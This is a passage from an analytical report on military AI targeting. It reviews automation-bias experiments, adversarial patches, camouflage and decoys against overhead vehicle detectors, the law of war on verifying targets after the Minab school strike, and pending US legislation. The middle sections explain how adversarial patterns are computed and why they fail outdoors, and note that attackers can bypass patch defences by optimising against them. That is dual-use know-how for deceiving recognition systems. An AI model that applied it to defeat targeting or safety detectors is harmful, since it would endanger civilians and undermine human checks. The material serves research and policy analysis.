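Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. The aircraft task is closer to some military work, but its participants were West Point cadets, who are in their early twenties and have not yet commanded anyone. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers, who may be either more or less prone to these errors.

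Some differences between the laboratory and the field probably make the experiments look too reassuring. A participant reviews ten or a dozen cases in one sitting, while an analyst may review dozens a day for weeks. The participant also sees wrong advice far more often than the user of a good system would, which should keep the participant suspicious. Other differences have the opposite effect. Real analysts may have hours and several sources of intelligence, whereas the cadets had seconds and one picture. These studies can't show which effect is larger, so their percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often soldiers follow bad advice in war.

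Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation's influence. Kahn and colleagues note that if commanders write standing procedures instructing personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the harm comes from those commanders and not from the operator's bias. They suggest testing this with teams.

The most important missing evidence for a case like Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated records, concerns people's failure to act when no alert appears. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors of omission because their participants could correct an answer only if advice had appeared. An experiment could give two groups of analysts the same list of supposed military buildings, one of which is now a school. Only one group would also get software that they believe will detect outdated entries, but that does not flag the school.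 If that group finds the school less often, the difference would measure how much the lack of an alert discourages people from checking for themselves.

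## Camouflage patterns and decoys that deceive machine vision

The researchers in those experiments decided which advice would be wrong. In war, an enemy can similarly influence a machine's errors by changing what its cameras record. The enemy may want to hide a real target or make something else look like one, and these two kinds of deception have different consequences.

If nets or paint keep a detector from marking a missile launcher, no label reaches a reviewer and the launcher can still fire. If the detector marks a plywood decoy as a launcher, the force may waste a missile on it. The strike could also kill people if someone parks the decoy beside a block of flats, because the commander would weigh the expected deaths against the value of destroying a real launcher.

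Decoys and camouflage made from wood, nets and paint can deceive people as well as machines. An adversarial pattern, which a program computes to make a recognition model miss or mislabel an object, often deceives only the model. A person can still recognize a car with a garish printed sheet on its roof, for example. Human review is therefore a good check against most computed patterns but a poor one against a well-made decoy. It works only if the reviewer looks at the image, and a pattern that hides a car from the model also removes the detection box that would have drawn the reviewer's attention to it.

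### How a program computes a pattern

A program computes an adversarial pattern by adjusting the colours of a patch in the picture until the correct label scores lower, without changing the trained model. In the earlier example, a detector produced raw numbers of 4 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus, which gave "launcher" a score of 0.94. If a patch lowers the launcher number to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the score for "launcher" falls to 0.31 and "lorry" becomes the top label with 0.51.

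The same method can produce a decoy by raising a score where there is no target. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pasted computed patches into aerial and satellite pictures and ran several versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on them. One version still found almost as many real vehicles as before, but it also marked many false ones. Its recall score, which drops when a model misses real vehicles, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, while its precision score, which drops when a model marks things that are not there, fell from 0.71 to 0.02. On another version both scores fell nearly to zero, so the patch hid real vehicles as well.

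A pattern that works in one picture is of little use on a moving car. The program therefore looks for a single pattern that lowers the average score over many pictures and conditions:

minimise over δ: the average of S(x, t, δ) over all x and t

Here δ is the pattern, x is a picture, t is a set of conditions such as size, angle and brightness, and S is the score the model gives the correct label.

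This averaging makes the pattern much weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the loss in a simulator. They placed a two-metre patterned sheet on a vehicle's roof to attack a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they fitted the pattern to one picture, the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the sheet. With a single pattern for all vehicles and heights, it lost 6.5%, or 3% when the pattern used only colours and shapes that a printer could reproduce. A picture of a small patch hiding a whole vehicle may therefore show a pattern that works in few other pictures.

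### What weakens a pattern outdoors

Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, so Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find which ones their printer could produce, and restricted the pattern to those. Compared with an idealised set of colours, this strengthened the attack on three of six conventional segmentation models and weakened it on two of four detectors. Requiring coarse shapes and a plausible design weakened the attack more. In a separate comparison with a smaller sheet, a pattern with none of these limits hid 4.2% of vehicles from one model, compared with 0.1% for a pattern that met all of them.

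A camera captures less of a pattern's detail from farther away. In the simulated pictures, each pixel covered about 5.6 cm of ground, so a two-metre sheet was about 36 pixels wide. The pattern was 256 cells wide, so each pixel averaged the colours of a block about seven cells wide and seven high. In a satellite picture with 30 cm pixels, the whole sheet would be fewer than seven pixels wide. The sheet hid 69% of the vehicles that the model had recognised without it when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up, but less than 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

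Those figures are for cameras looking almost straight down. Across all heights, success fell from 29% within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees, where a sheet on a roof looks like a thin sliver. Light made less difference, with success at 17% in the morning and 11% in the evening. The simulation tested only three vehicles, so the trends are more reliable than the exact percentages.

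An attacker can make a camouflage pattern less dependent on viewing angle by covering the car's body with it. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests this in a driving simulator, with views from eight elevation angles and every two degrees around the car. Repainting a car takes more work than attaching a removable sheet, and the driver cannot take the pattern off when the enemy changes its software.

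### Tests on real and model vehicles

The best result with full-sized cars comes from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), in which Du, Chen and colleagues filmed three cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres and ran the detector YOLOv3 on the footage. Printed patterns on or around the cars reduced the detector's average score to between 20% and 75% of its level without them, depending on the car, the light and where the pattern lay.

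A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's threshold. Suppose the detector normally gives the car 0.9 and draws a box at 0.5 or above. A fall to 20% of the normal score leaves 0.18 and no box, but a fall to 75% leaves 0.68, and the box remains. Du and colleagues also had favourable conditions, because they knew the detector completely and had computed the patterns from footage of the same two places.

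The digital test poorly predicted which pattern would work best outdoors. On a computer, strips laid around the car cut the score by 81% and a roof pattern cut it by 71%. In the street, the roof pattern generally did better, perhaps because it moves with the car, while strips on the ground can easily lie slightly out of place.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report a similar contrast, but their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and gives the same numbers, so it is not a second outdoor test. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless count Woo and Lee's work as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical attacks.

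In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a computed roof pattern reduced YOLOv3's accuracy from 56% to 6%, while a random pattern of the same size reduced it to 20%. By that measure, 72% of the drop came from putting any busy patch on the car. The computed pattern had a clearer advantage in reducing the detector's confidence, which it cut by 73%, compared with 29% for the random pattern. Simulated weather alone lowered accuracy on unpatched cars to 34%.

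Hartnett and colleagues at RAND and Georgetown University fixed printed patches about 1.2 metres square to a Jeep in the Californian desert, laid others on the ground along its route, and filmed it with a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, and concluded that such patterns posed no serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time.

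That conclusion was too broad for their evidence. They designed one group of patches for satellite images in which each patch would span 48 metres of ground, then printed them at about a fortieth of that width. In a digital check, shrinking a patch or its background to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect, yet they had designed only one of their eight patches to withstand changes of size. The printed patches did produce false detections when photographed close up with a mobile phone. The experiment is good evidence that a careless attacker will fail, but weaker evidence that a careful one will.

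The newest physical tests have used toys. Shrestha and colleagues put printed sheets on two die-cast cars and photographed them at distances that imitated drone heights. In the 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights, the sheet never hid a car. If the true success rate were 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05), so the experiment does not rule out the 12.1% success rate found in simulation. The pictures also came from only seven poses, and if results tend to be the same for pictures of the same pose, the true rate could be as high as about 35%.

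*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test with an 18-centimetre printed car in a nearly dark room, where a projector supplied the surrounding scene. In every aerial scene, the detector's confidence in the car stayed below 0.55 with one kind of camouflage and below 0.22 with another. The test had too few pictures to calculate the usual accuracy score, and light is easier to control in a dark room than outdoors.

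### Models the attacker has not seen

An enemy seldom has a copy of the detector it wants to deceive, but it can compute a pattern that deceives a similar model and hope the pattern also works on the detector.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested clothing patterns designed to deceive machine vision. A program divided a pattern into 256 cells of camouflage colours and moved the cells without changing the colours. The result resembles the angular "splinter" camouflage that armies already use. The researchers put it on computer-generated people and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses people or marks them wrongly. The detector YOLOv10 scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with a random arrangement of the same cells, depending on the colours, and between 0.26 and 0.29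 with the computed arrangement.

The same patterns also worked on 2024 and 2025 versions of YOLO that they had not been computed for. Average precision fell by a mean of 0.37, ranging from 0.18 on the most resistant model to 0.51 on the least. But these models all belong to one family and were trained on the same images, and related models tend to make the same mistakes, so an enemy who uses a different kind of detector may be harder to deceive.

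The pattern also depended on its colours. Recolouring the finished design from another palette removed most of the effect, and the pattern tolerated only small changes to a single colour. Mud, fading or a poor dye could also weaken the effect, though the researchers left tests on real cloth for later.

Shrestha and colleagues found that a camouflage pattern's effect on one model was a poor guide to its effect on others. They computed their pattern against one segmentation model and one detector, then tried it on other models. It hid about 15% of vehicles from the original segmentation model, 78% from a different one and less than 2% from a larger version of the original. An attacker who could test a pattern only on their own model would not know which of these results to expect.

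Detectors were much more resistant. They stopped detecting 3% to 7% of vehicles under the computed sheet, and 1% to 5% under an ordinary printed sheet of the same size. Even the detector that the researchers had attacked directly lost only about 5%. Woo and Lee's 50-point fall may have been larger because they used an older model or a different measure, or because their patch covered more of the car.

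| Study | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Real cars, 40 and 60 m | Normal score | 20–75% of normal score |
| Woo and Lee | YOLOv3 | Digital | 56% accuracy | 6%, or 20% with a random patch |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Digital | 0.71 precision | 0.02 precision |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Real Jeep, mostly 120 m | Usually detected | No frame with the intended effect |
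| Shrestha and colleagues | Four detectors | Simulated | All detected | 3–7% lost, or 1–5% with an ordinary sheet |
| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet | Model cars | 21 of 21 detected | 21 of 21 detected |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage* | YOLOv10 | Rendered people | 0.59–0.70 average precision | 0.26–0.29 |

An enemy can sometimes recover a drone's recognition model from its wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had used AI to choose its own target. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found an Nvidia computer module with readable, unencrypted object-recognition software. If the readable files included the trained model, Ukrainian engineers could use it to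 compute camouflage patterns and test them as often as they liked. Russia could respond by encrypting the software or retraining the model, and a pattern that worked in July might then fail by September.

### Defences and attackers who know them

Some defences search a picture for a patch and cover or smooth it before the detector runs. Others add patched pictures to the training set, so the model learns to recognise a vehicle despite the pattern. Still others process the picture in a partly random way, which makes it harder for an attacker to compute a pattern in advance.

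Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 pictures with 94 types of patch. Training on these varied pictures improved existing defences by 15.09% on a standard measure of detection accuracy. However, attackers could substantially bypass a defence by including it in their calculations and searching for a pattern that still worked with the defence in place. Defences with complex or random processing resisted these attacks relatively well, as did those that rely on properties common to all patches.

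The comparison also showed that how accurately a program located the patch was a poor way to judge how well it protected the detector. Measuring whether the detector could still find the object was better. For example, a program might locate a pattern on a car's roof perfectly but blot out most of the car along with it.

Shrestha and colleagues suggest that realistic printed patterns may be harder for some defences to locate because they lack the fine, abrupt texture those defences detect, but they did not test any defences. They also note that a test needs an ordinary sheet for comparison. Without one, a defence could appear to counter the printed pattern when it is only countering an effect that any object on the roof would cause.

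Woo and Lee propose checking whether detections stay consistent between video frames. A pattern that works only from certain heights and angles could make a car disappear from the detections and reappear as a drone flies past. Maven's first detectors lost and regained objects in the same way without any enemy pattern, so this check would raise many false alarms unless the detector was normally consistent.

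ARI wants Congress to require suppliers of military AI to demonstrate robustness before they win a contract, and to document known ways their systems fail. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that such a test should include new patterns designed to defeat the system's defence, because a supplier who tries only old patterns can report a high score for a defence that an informed enemy could get round.

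A reviewer who notices a strange printed sheet on a lorry has a reason to look closer, but the sheet does not prove that the lorry is military, because civilian drivers near the front also have good reason to hide from drones. Researchers are working on less conspicuous patterns. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that reportedly works against detectors from changing viewpoints and makes people less likely to notice the wearer. If that holds outside the experiments, human reviewers will be a weaker check on computed patterns than they are now.

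### Decoys in Ukraine

Most decoys in Ukraine are much simpler. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. Russian drone crews had filmed the copies and passed their positions to warships in the Black Sea.

Other decoys imitate a target's heat or radar return. The Czech company Inflatech says its inflatable tanks and launchers reproduce both. Russia uses radar decoys on a large scale. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that Russia was sending cheap unarmed drones into Ukraine among armed ones so that air-defence crews would spend ammunition on them. Some carry a reflector that strengthens their radar echo, so that a light foam aircraft resembles a larger armed one on the screen.

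The count of ten missiles comes from the side that built the decoys and had an interest in advertising their success. If the count is right, the wooden HIMARS deceived people watching drone video, perhaps only briefly. This was not a test of recognition software, but software would probably do no better on a good copy, because the carpenters copied the features it uses to identify a launcher.

A decoy is more dangerous to a verification procedure than a computed pattern because an analyst who examines the picture of a decoy that deceived the detector is likely to be deceived too. In the earlier calculation, decoys that fooled both checks made up nearly half of the objects that passed.

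### Tyres on Russian aircraft

In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings and bodies. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones, and that NATO did not know whether they would have any effect.

Schuyler Moore of US Central Command gave a different explanation for the tyres on aircraft wings in 2024. According to The War Zone, she said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft when there are tyres on its wings. The outlet connected this with missiles that compare their camera's image with a stored picture of the target.

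Such image matching is much older than modern recognition models. Tomahawk missiles have used it since the 1980s, according to a November 2026 study of Russian weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group. The missiles' system, DSMAC, compares the ground below with stored pictures to determine the missile's position without satellite navigation. A recognition model compares a picture with what it has learned about a whole class of objects, while a matching system needs a close resemblance to a particular stored view. Tyres could interfere with both, because they break up the straight edges of the wings and cover large areas of even colour.

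The Russians didn't need a computer to work out how to arrange tyres on their aircraft. In that respect the tyres are like nets and paint, even if they were meant to fool software. A force can also adapt to them fairly easily, by adding pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to the training set or storing a newer picture in the missile.

Neither official offered evidence that the tyres worked, and the tyres did not protect every aircraft. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, flew small drones from lorries into several Russian air bases, and its footage shows drones reaching bombers with tyres on their wings. The SBU said that operators steered the drones and that software could take over if the connection failed. The raid is therefore weak evidence of how the tyres affect a missile without an operator, but it suggests that a person watching the video could still pick out the bomber.

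### What Ukrainian developers report

Camouflage limits machine vision at the front, according to Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He told Military Times that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). He thought it worked well in massive offensives, where vehicles move in the open.

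Matviyuk's figure is an estimate from experience, not a published test. It does not include the number of targets or separate vehicles that the software failed to recognise from those it recognised but could not follow. It also covers only one company's drones. But Matviyuk sells these systems and wants them to be more autonomous, so he has little reason to exaggerate how often they fail.

Matviyuk gave protecting civilians as a separate reason why the drone strikes only on an operator's command. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone described the same policy. The operator is there mainly to stop the software from attacking the wrong targets, which is a different problem from the missed targets that camouflage causes. Even if a detector could find every vehicle under a net, there would still have to be a way to distinguish military lorries from civilian ones.

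The two problems are connected, however, because users of a detector that misses more than half of the targets will be tempted to lower its threshold. The operator may then have to reject more tractors and sheds than a test on uncovered vehicles would suggest.

An operator can check a target only while the video reaches him. Jamming is common in Ukraine, and developers add automatic guidance partly so that a drone can finish its attack after losing the connection. LB.ua reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company. The drones' software helps pick out a particular target within a base, lock on to it and guide the drone to it, with or without a pilot, even under jamming. If the operator chooses the target before the connection fails, his check covers only what he could see at that distance. A wooden launcher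 that looks real from a kilometre away may be obviously wooden from 50 metres, but by then he can no longer call off the attack.

### Whether computed patterns have worked in war

No public evidence shows that a computed pattern has deceived a military recognition system in combat. The documented threats are nets, paint, decoys and improvised covers such as tyres. This fits the experiments, in which patterns lost much of their effect with distance, a change of angle or an unfamiliar model. A net is cheap, hides a vehicle from most directions, and works against both people and software that nobody has studied. Hartnett and colleagues argued that a computed pattern interests an attacker only when it works better than such simple methods. None of the tests above compared one with an ordinary camouflage net.

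That lack of evidence supports only limited conclusions, because an army with a working pattern would keep it secret and its enemy might never notice that its detector was failing to mark targets. Fraunhofer's approach could also add little cost, since armies already print coloured patterns on uniforms and nets. If the colours stayed the same, a computed pattern is unlikely to be worse than the present one at hiding things from people. The results with rendered clothing are promising enough to justify a trial with real cloth.

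Small attack drones may be easier to deceive in this way than satellites or high-flying aircraft because they come close. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the pattern was far more effective at 20 or 30 metres than at 60. But drones often approach at a shallow angle, from which a roof pattern did nothing, and they would be close enough for the pattern to work only in the last seconds of flight. Disrupting the drone's aim at that point may save the vehicle but send the drone into whatever is beside it.

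The Molfar Intelligence Institute writes that Russia already uses drones and missiles that lock on to a target automatically and continue after losing contact with the operator. It adds that Ukrainian intelligence has reported drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets on their own. Even a crude pattern that any person would see through could fool such a weapon, because nobody looks at the picture before it strikes.

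## The legal duty to verify a target

The law of war places the duty to verify a target on the people who plan or decide on an attack, even if a machine makes the final choice of what to hit. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires them to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking a military objective, and not civilians, civilian objects or something with special protection, such as a hospital.

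An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab school strike, treats those last words as critical. A building's status depends on how people use it now, regardless of what it was when it was first listed.

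Article 57 doesn't list the checks a force must make. Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that each strike calls for different measures. A completed form alone therefore doesn't prove that a force complied. To prove a breach, a critic has to show both that nobody made a particular check and that the check was feasible.

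### What counts as feasible

Lawyers usually explain "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. For Wolf, a check is feasible, and so required, if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military drawbacks, which may be delay, extra staff, more danger to troops or targets that escape. A commander who deliberately attacks a civilian object cannot use these drawbacks as a defence, because the prohibition on such attacks has no exception for feasibility.

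Suppose a further check would halve a system's errors but take 20 minutes per target. If 200 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, checking them all takes about 333 hours and prevents 100 wrong strikes, or one for every 3.3 hours. If only 10 are wrong, the same work prevents five, or one for every 67 hours. On Wolf's reading, the law might require the check in the first case but not in the second. A force that has never measured the system's error rate can't make this comparison, so he lists measuring it as the first possible precaution when choosing how a system will classify people.

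Hours and lives have no common unit, and the commander who wants to strike makes the comparison. Human Rights Watch argued in a June 2026 briefing that time pressure a force imposes on itself cannot excuse a failure to verify. A Patriot crew has a minute because the enemy fired a missile, whereas a staff that has to review 1,000 buildings before the first day of a war has little time because its own commanders chose the date and the number.

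### Doubt and late information

Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, the force must presume that it is not. Article 50(1) similarly requires the force to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Neither article gives a percentage, and Wolf leaves open what probability is enough to treat someone as a target. Like optional vetting, the presumptions help only if somebody doubts the classification.

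Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty applies to those who carry out an attack as well as those who plan it. A pilot who sees children in the yard of a supposed barracks has to break off, even if a general approved the strike. But a ship's crew firing a cruise missile at coordinates may never see anything that would reveal a mistake.

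### States outside the treaty

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary international law, and that it covers wars against armed groups as well as wars between states. Customary law binds states because they generally follow it as law. *When Intelligence Fails* also treats Articles 52 and 57 as customary law, and cites a paragraph of the Pentagon's law of war manual on the presumption that schools are civilian.

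In American practice, however, a commander satisfies the rule against attacking civilian objects if he reasonably and in good faith believes that the target is lawful, because he can act only on the information he has. Just Security points out that the dispute is then about whether the belief was reasonable, and that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful. Whether a belief was reasonable depends largely on what the staff did to test it, so checks matter under the American rule too.

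### Wolf's analysis stage by stage

Wolf argues that the duty to verify a target begins long before anyone approves a decision-support system's output, because a mistake at any stage can put a civilian on the target list. Most legal writing about these systems concerns the person who gives that approval. Wolf cites the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets during operations.

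People still carry out the first stage, legal qualification. Even Lavender, according to the published account, was not used to decide that members of Hamas were lawful targets.

A force must next decide whether to use software at all. If a slower method that relies only on people would wrongly classify fewer civilians, the duty to verify may require it, even though the force would find fewer targets. Wolf adds that software is not necessarily less accurate, so a force has to compare the two methods.

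Engineers then choose the features that mark a person as a target. They might train a program on data in which the fighters belong mainly to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. In a district where everyone belongs to the first group, the program may flag civilians for their ethnicity. The engineers could have prevented this by choosing different features, but a reviewer would struggle to correct it one name at a time. Wolf adds that if the features produce an extremely high rate of false positives and reviewers do not correct them, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits even if the alternative has serious disadvantages.

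Choosing the threshold score is also part of the duty to verify. In Wolf's example, 99% of the people who fully match a profile are real targets, but only half of all real targets fully match it. Among 1,000 militants, the program would find 500 and wrongly flag about five civilians. If a lower threshold found another 300 militants but wrongly flagged another 75 civilians (invented figures), a commander would have to justify accepting the additional errors to find more militants. Wolf says commanders must quantify and balance these errors but gives no acceptable ratio. On this analysis, the Israeli army was deciding how much verification to give up when it reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets.

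A reviewer sees a name only after these decisions have been made. The reviewer can ask whether the proposal looks right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test, or apply a feature that the program has not used. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a complex score in the time available. The number of errors a plausibility test catches probably depends on the reviewer's training, working hours and time for each case. Wolf lists the same factors as ways to reduce automation bias. Each can be a feasible precaution, so a force that allows 20 seconds per name has to be able to explain why it could not allow more.

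Finding the person is a separate stage from classification and has its own errors. A stricter standard for a face match, for example, will produce fewer false matches but more missed ones. Wolf notes that current targeting manuals don't separate the two stages.

### Whether a machine's output can count as verification

Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give a machine's output. Some treat it like any other source. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check themselves, such as an informant's. Israel argues that its staff verify a target proposed by software just as they verify any other.

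In the opposing view, a reviewer who approves a classification without being able to examine its basis has not verified it. Gbele argues that having a human make the decision is not enough if opaque or poorly tested software has produced or filtered the information behind it. Commanders must therefore assess the software's reliability as well as the target. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) similarly questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve a system's final output without looking at its data and assumptions.

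Taken strictly, this second view would rule out almost any score that combines hundreds of features. It would also rule out much ordinary intelligence, since a commander can't inspect an informant's memory. He can ask how often the informant has been right and whether anyone else reports the same thing, and he can ask the same questions about software. An output deserves some weight if the force has measured its errors in similar conditions and the other sources don't draw on the same data.

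By that test, a Lavender score supported by two independent human sources, which the army reportedly required before the war, could count as verification, but a score and a check that the suspect is male could hardly be enough.

Article 36 of the protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Gbele notes that lawyers have debated whether decision-support software is a means or method of warfare. If it is, states party to the protocol must review the software before they use it, as well as checking the targets it proposes.

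### The legal analyses of Minab

Both published analyses suggest that American forces failed to do everything feasible to verify the target before they struck the school in Minab. *When Intelligence Fails* says the duty is hard to reconcile with the use of years-old data, because the site was fixed, the United States could observe it, and unclassified satellite images showed the building's civilian use. Neglecting a feasible check would itself be a breach, separate from that of hitting a civilian object.

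Gbele adds the lawyer Marko Milanovic's argument that journalists identified the school from public sources, so the military could presumably have done so too. The comparison is a little unfair, because the journalists were looking up a building they knew had been hit, while the planners had more than 1,000 targets. But Gbele also cites a New York Times report that intelligence officers are expected to consult imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is out of date. That expectation makes it hard to argue that such a check is infeasible.

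The American commanders' best defence would be that they had to act quickly. A delay might have let Iran move its missiles and aircraft, which could have put American forces at a serious military disadvantage. This argument is weaker for a naval compound, because it would still have been there on the second day.

The known error in this case was in a database entry that a person could read, so opaque software matters less here than the general debate suggests. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security notes that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the mistake. The analysis suggests that Maven may have made matters worse by making the old entry seem more reliable than it was, but seeing how the software worked would have helped only if it showed how old the entry was.

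Breaking the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, and the United States is not a party to it. *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that a mistake caused by old data falls well short of intent. CNN reported that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. This strengthens the case that they neglected a precaution, but it doesn't show that they knew the building was a school. The UN mission found recklessness, which is more serious than negligence, but lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough for this crime.

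An American court-martial would be more realistic. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence for service members to neglect a duty they knew or should have known about. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school, but they would have to connect the failure to a particular person, which will be difficult if several agencies each assumed that another had checked.

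If officers learned the result of the first missile strike while they could still stop the other two, they had to reconsider the attack. If they fired all three missiles under a fixed plan with no pause, *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that the lack of any reassessment could itself conflict with the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

### Whether to extend Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase still lacks a clear definition. The directive does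 not cover software that only recommends targets.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets military policy, would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this would include software for developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that ordinary planning brings together many specialists whose different expertise acts as a check, but that it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision.

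*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The practical advantage is that the software would then have to be tested. The directive doesn't currently require anyone to test whether a program like Maven drops warnings when it turns database entries into recommendations.

One argument against extension is that the law of war and the American targeting manual already apply to every strike, whatever tools the staff used. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event noted that Admiral Cooper had confirmed the use of AI against Iran but said that people make the final decisions to strike. The phrase "materially influence" is also so broad that it could cover a translation program. If every new version had needed lengthy approval, the companies that retrained Maven's algorithms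 overnight for Ukraine might have finished too late. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that targeting AI needs legislative oversight, but he worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

The existing rules would probably have been enough at Minab if staff had rigorously checked the building, and extending the directive would not have corrected the Defense Intelligence Agency's record. But staff can properly check a target, as the existing rules require, only if they know what the software has already checked. A narrow extension requiring suppliers and commands to test and document the software's checks would give them that information without subjecting every software update to the full approval process for weapons.

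On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace and asked Hegseth in a letter what would reduce the risks to American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive needed updated definitions rather than a complete rewrite. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

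ARI wants the main protections in a statute because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

### The September hearing and the bills before it

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, spoke to members of the House at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The commission has a Democratic and a Republican co-chair but is not one of the committees that draft the defence bill.

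The main bills came in May and June, before the hearing. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* compares them and finds that nearly all require some form of human control, but none comprehensively defines it. The bills also don't specify how much time and information a reviewer needs, or how training should deal with automation bias.

Several Senate proposals contain more concrete provisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous AI outputs to a person for further review. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence and would make operators assess whether outputs comply with the law. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton want the Pentagon to study whether working with AI erodes people's skills, which could show whether reviewers gradually lose the ability to catch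 mistakes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of these proposals in its own draft of the defence bill. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and the Pentagon would have to train them to question and override its output. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. Those records would help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab, and reviewers before a strike if they could consult them in time. However, the office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

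None of this was law in October, when *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged Congress to include strong safeguards. The two chambers usually pass a compromise bill in December or January.

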